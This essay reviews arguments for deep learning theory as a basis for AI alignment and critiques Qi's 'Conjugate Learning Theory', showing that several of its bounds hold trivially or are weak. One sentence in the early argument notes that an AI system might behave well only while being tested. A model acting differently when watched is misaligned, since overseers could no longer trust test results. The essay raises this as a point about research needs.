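Hoogland's case for theory starts with steam engines, which engineers had improved by tinkering. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Hoogland says it also asked for research into how engines behave at higher temperatures and pressures, and that thermodynamics followed decades later. Hoogland thinks AI is at a similar stage, with guardrails resembling safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities resembling pressure tests, but doubts that tests will be enough in the long run. Simon and colleagues also cite steam engines, and add that the first aeroplanes helped motivate a theory of flight that improved later designs.

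The steam engine is a weaker argument for investing in theory than it seems. The committee's safety measures came before thermodynamics and didn't depend on it, and a theory of heat can't show which boiler has a weak seam. A better argument is that an AI system, unlike a boiler, might behave well just for a test. An engineer can test a boiler above its working pressure and trust the result, but AI developers may need to understand what training has produced as well as how the system behaves.

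Hoogland also argues that most alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data. The same technique that trains a model to predict web pages will train it to follow safety rules if developers give it examples of following them. A theory of how data shape a network would therefore apply directly to alignment.

*Quick Paper Review* makes the main argument against giving a framework much weight, which is that theory has been of little practical use so far. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually took decades to develop and that deep learning's practical success is recent. They also point to "local theories" of small parts of the learning process, which have already helped people design optimisers and trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. This is a fair reply, but many of these successes make training cheaper or better, and it takes a further argument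 to show that they make the trained model safer.

AI systems are also doing a growing share of research, so people who start work on a theory now may find that AI finishes it first. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that the big advances will probably come from people working with AI, and that people need a theory they can follow unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. The reviewer finds these replies the weakest part of their defence, largely because of doubts about how useful current work is.

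The point about oversight seems right, but it shows only that people should be able to understand and check a theory, not that they should spend years developing it by hand. AI may make proofs easy to produce, but someone still has to run experiments to check whether a theorem's conditions hold in real networks. Selective reporting also gets worse when theories are easy to produce. If AI systems produced 1,000 unsound frameworks, and each had a 9% chance of passing some test, about 90 would pass. It would therefore make sense for alignment researchers to shift effort from proving theorems to designing tests that a wrong theory would fail.

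### Assessing a new framework

Binchuan Qi's *Conjugate Learning Theory* (February 2026) is a good paper to practise on because it has drawn little debate so far. Qi proposes a single framework to explain both why networks train successfully and why they generalise, and writes that the experiments confirm "the correctness of the proposed framework".

The central theorem links a network's errors to its gradients. For one training example, let $e$ list the errors in the network's outputs, and let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes with each parameter. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as $g=J^{\mathsf T}e$, so with $A=JJ^{\mathsf T}$,

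$$\|g\|^2=e^{\mathsf T}Ae\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\frac{\|g\|^2}{\lambda_{\max}(A)}\le\|e\|^2\le\frac{\|g\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}(A)}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $A$. Qi calls $A$ the structure matrix, but it is also the neural tangent kernel of an input with itself. If its eigenvalues run from 1 to 100 and the squared gradient is 1, the squared error is between 0.01 and 1. If no eigenvalue is zero and the gradient vanishes for every example, the network fits every example perfectly.

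This holds for any network at any moment, whether its labels are true or random. Qi measured the bounds while training three types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they held throughout. Since they had to hold, this tests the code rather than the theory. Qi also argues that larger eigenvalues help reduce the error, but making every eigenvalue 100 times larger also makes the squared gradient for the same error 100 times larger, which leaves the bounds unchanged.

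By another theorem, stochastic gradient descent makes the gradients small, apart from a remainder. With batches of one example, the remainder is $4L(n-1)M$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the largest curvature of the loss, and $M$ is the largest change one step causes in the average loss on the other examples. With $n=50{,}000$, $L=10$ and $M=0.0001$, the remainder is about 200, which is too large to guarantee a good fit.

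Qi assumes a finite set of possible inputs and, for one result, nearly independent gradients, but acknowledges that this independence may break down during training. Qi also claims, less defensibly, that only distributions in the exponential family, which includes the normal and Poisson distributions, can be learned in practice from finite samples. This claim is based on a theorem about when a fixed number of summary statistics can replace a whole sample, not about which distributions can be learned. For example, the Cauchy distribution is outside the family, but the median of a large enough sample estimates its centre to any desired precision.

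The simplest of Qi's generalisation bounds is true but weak. The test loss can't exceed the worst possible loss, and the training loss can't fall below a certain floor, so the gap between test and training loss can't exceed the worst loss minus the floor. If the lowest probability a network ever gives to a class is 0.0001, its worst loss is 9.2 nats. If it also fits every training label, the floor is zero and the bound is 9.2 nats, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The bound is the same whether the labels are true or random. Qi writes that all its terms can be computed from the model and the training data, but the worst loss is a maximum over every possible input, and finding the worst input is one of the hardest parts of safety testing.

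A second bound uses the number of different outputs the network can produce. Its proof treats the network as fixed before the training data are drawn. Suppose the network that memorised random labels on CIFAR-10 gives 91% probability to its chosen class and 1% to each of the others. The formula then gives at most about a 1% chance that the gap between test and training loss exceeds 1 nat, but the real gap would be about 4 nats. The conjectured information bottleneck bound that Kawaguchi and colleagues corrected had the same flaw.

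Qi's sharpest prediction concerns depth and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. As a network gets deeper, the eigenvalues of $A$ should shrink without skip connections and can grow with them. Qi found this pattern in untrained networks with 1 to 100 repeated blocks. Vanishing gradients explain it much more simply. If each block halves the signal that passes back through it, less than a trillionth remains after 50 blocks, but a skip connection lets the signal bypass the block. Qi calls preventing vanishing gradients a well-known benefit of skip connections. Since both accounts predict the result, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a researcher whose credence started at 10% should stay at about 10%.

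The experiments don't test the generalisation bounds, so a small test could be most informative there. A researcher could train a few dozen small networks on CIFAR-10, randomising anywhere from none to all of the labels, and estimate the worst loss and the information terms for each. If Qi's measures are useful, they should rank the networks by their generalisation gap more accurately than the size of the weights does. If networks that memorised random labels score as well as those trained on true labels, the measures have failed. The whole test would probably take a day or so on one graphics card. Qi recommends these measures as a supplement to test sets in high-stakes fields such as medical diagnosis, so they should also provide information beyond what a test set of 1,000 labelled photographs gives.
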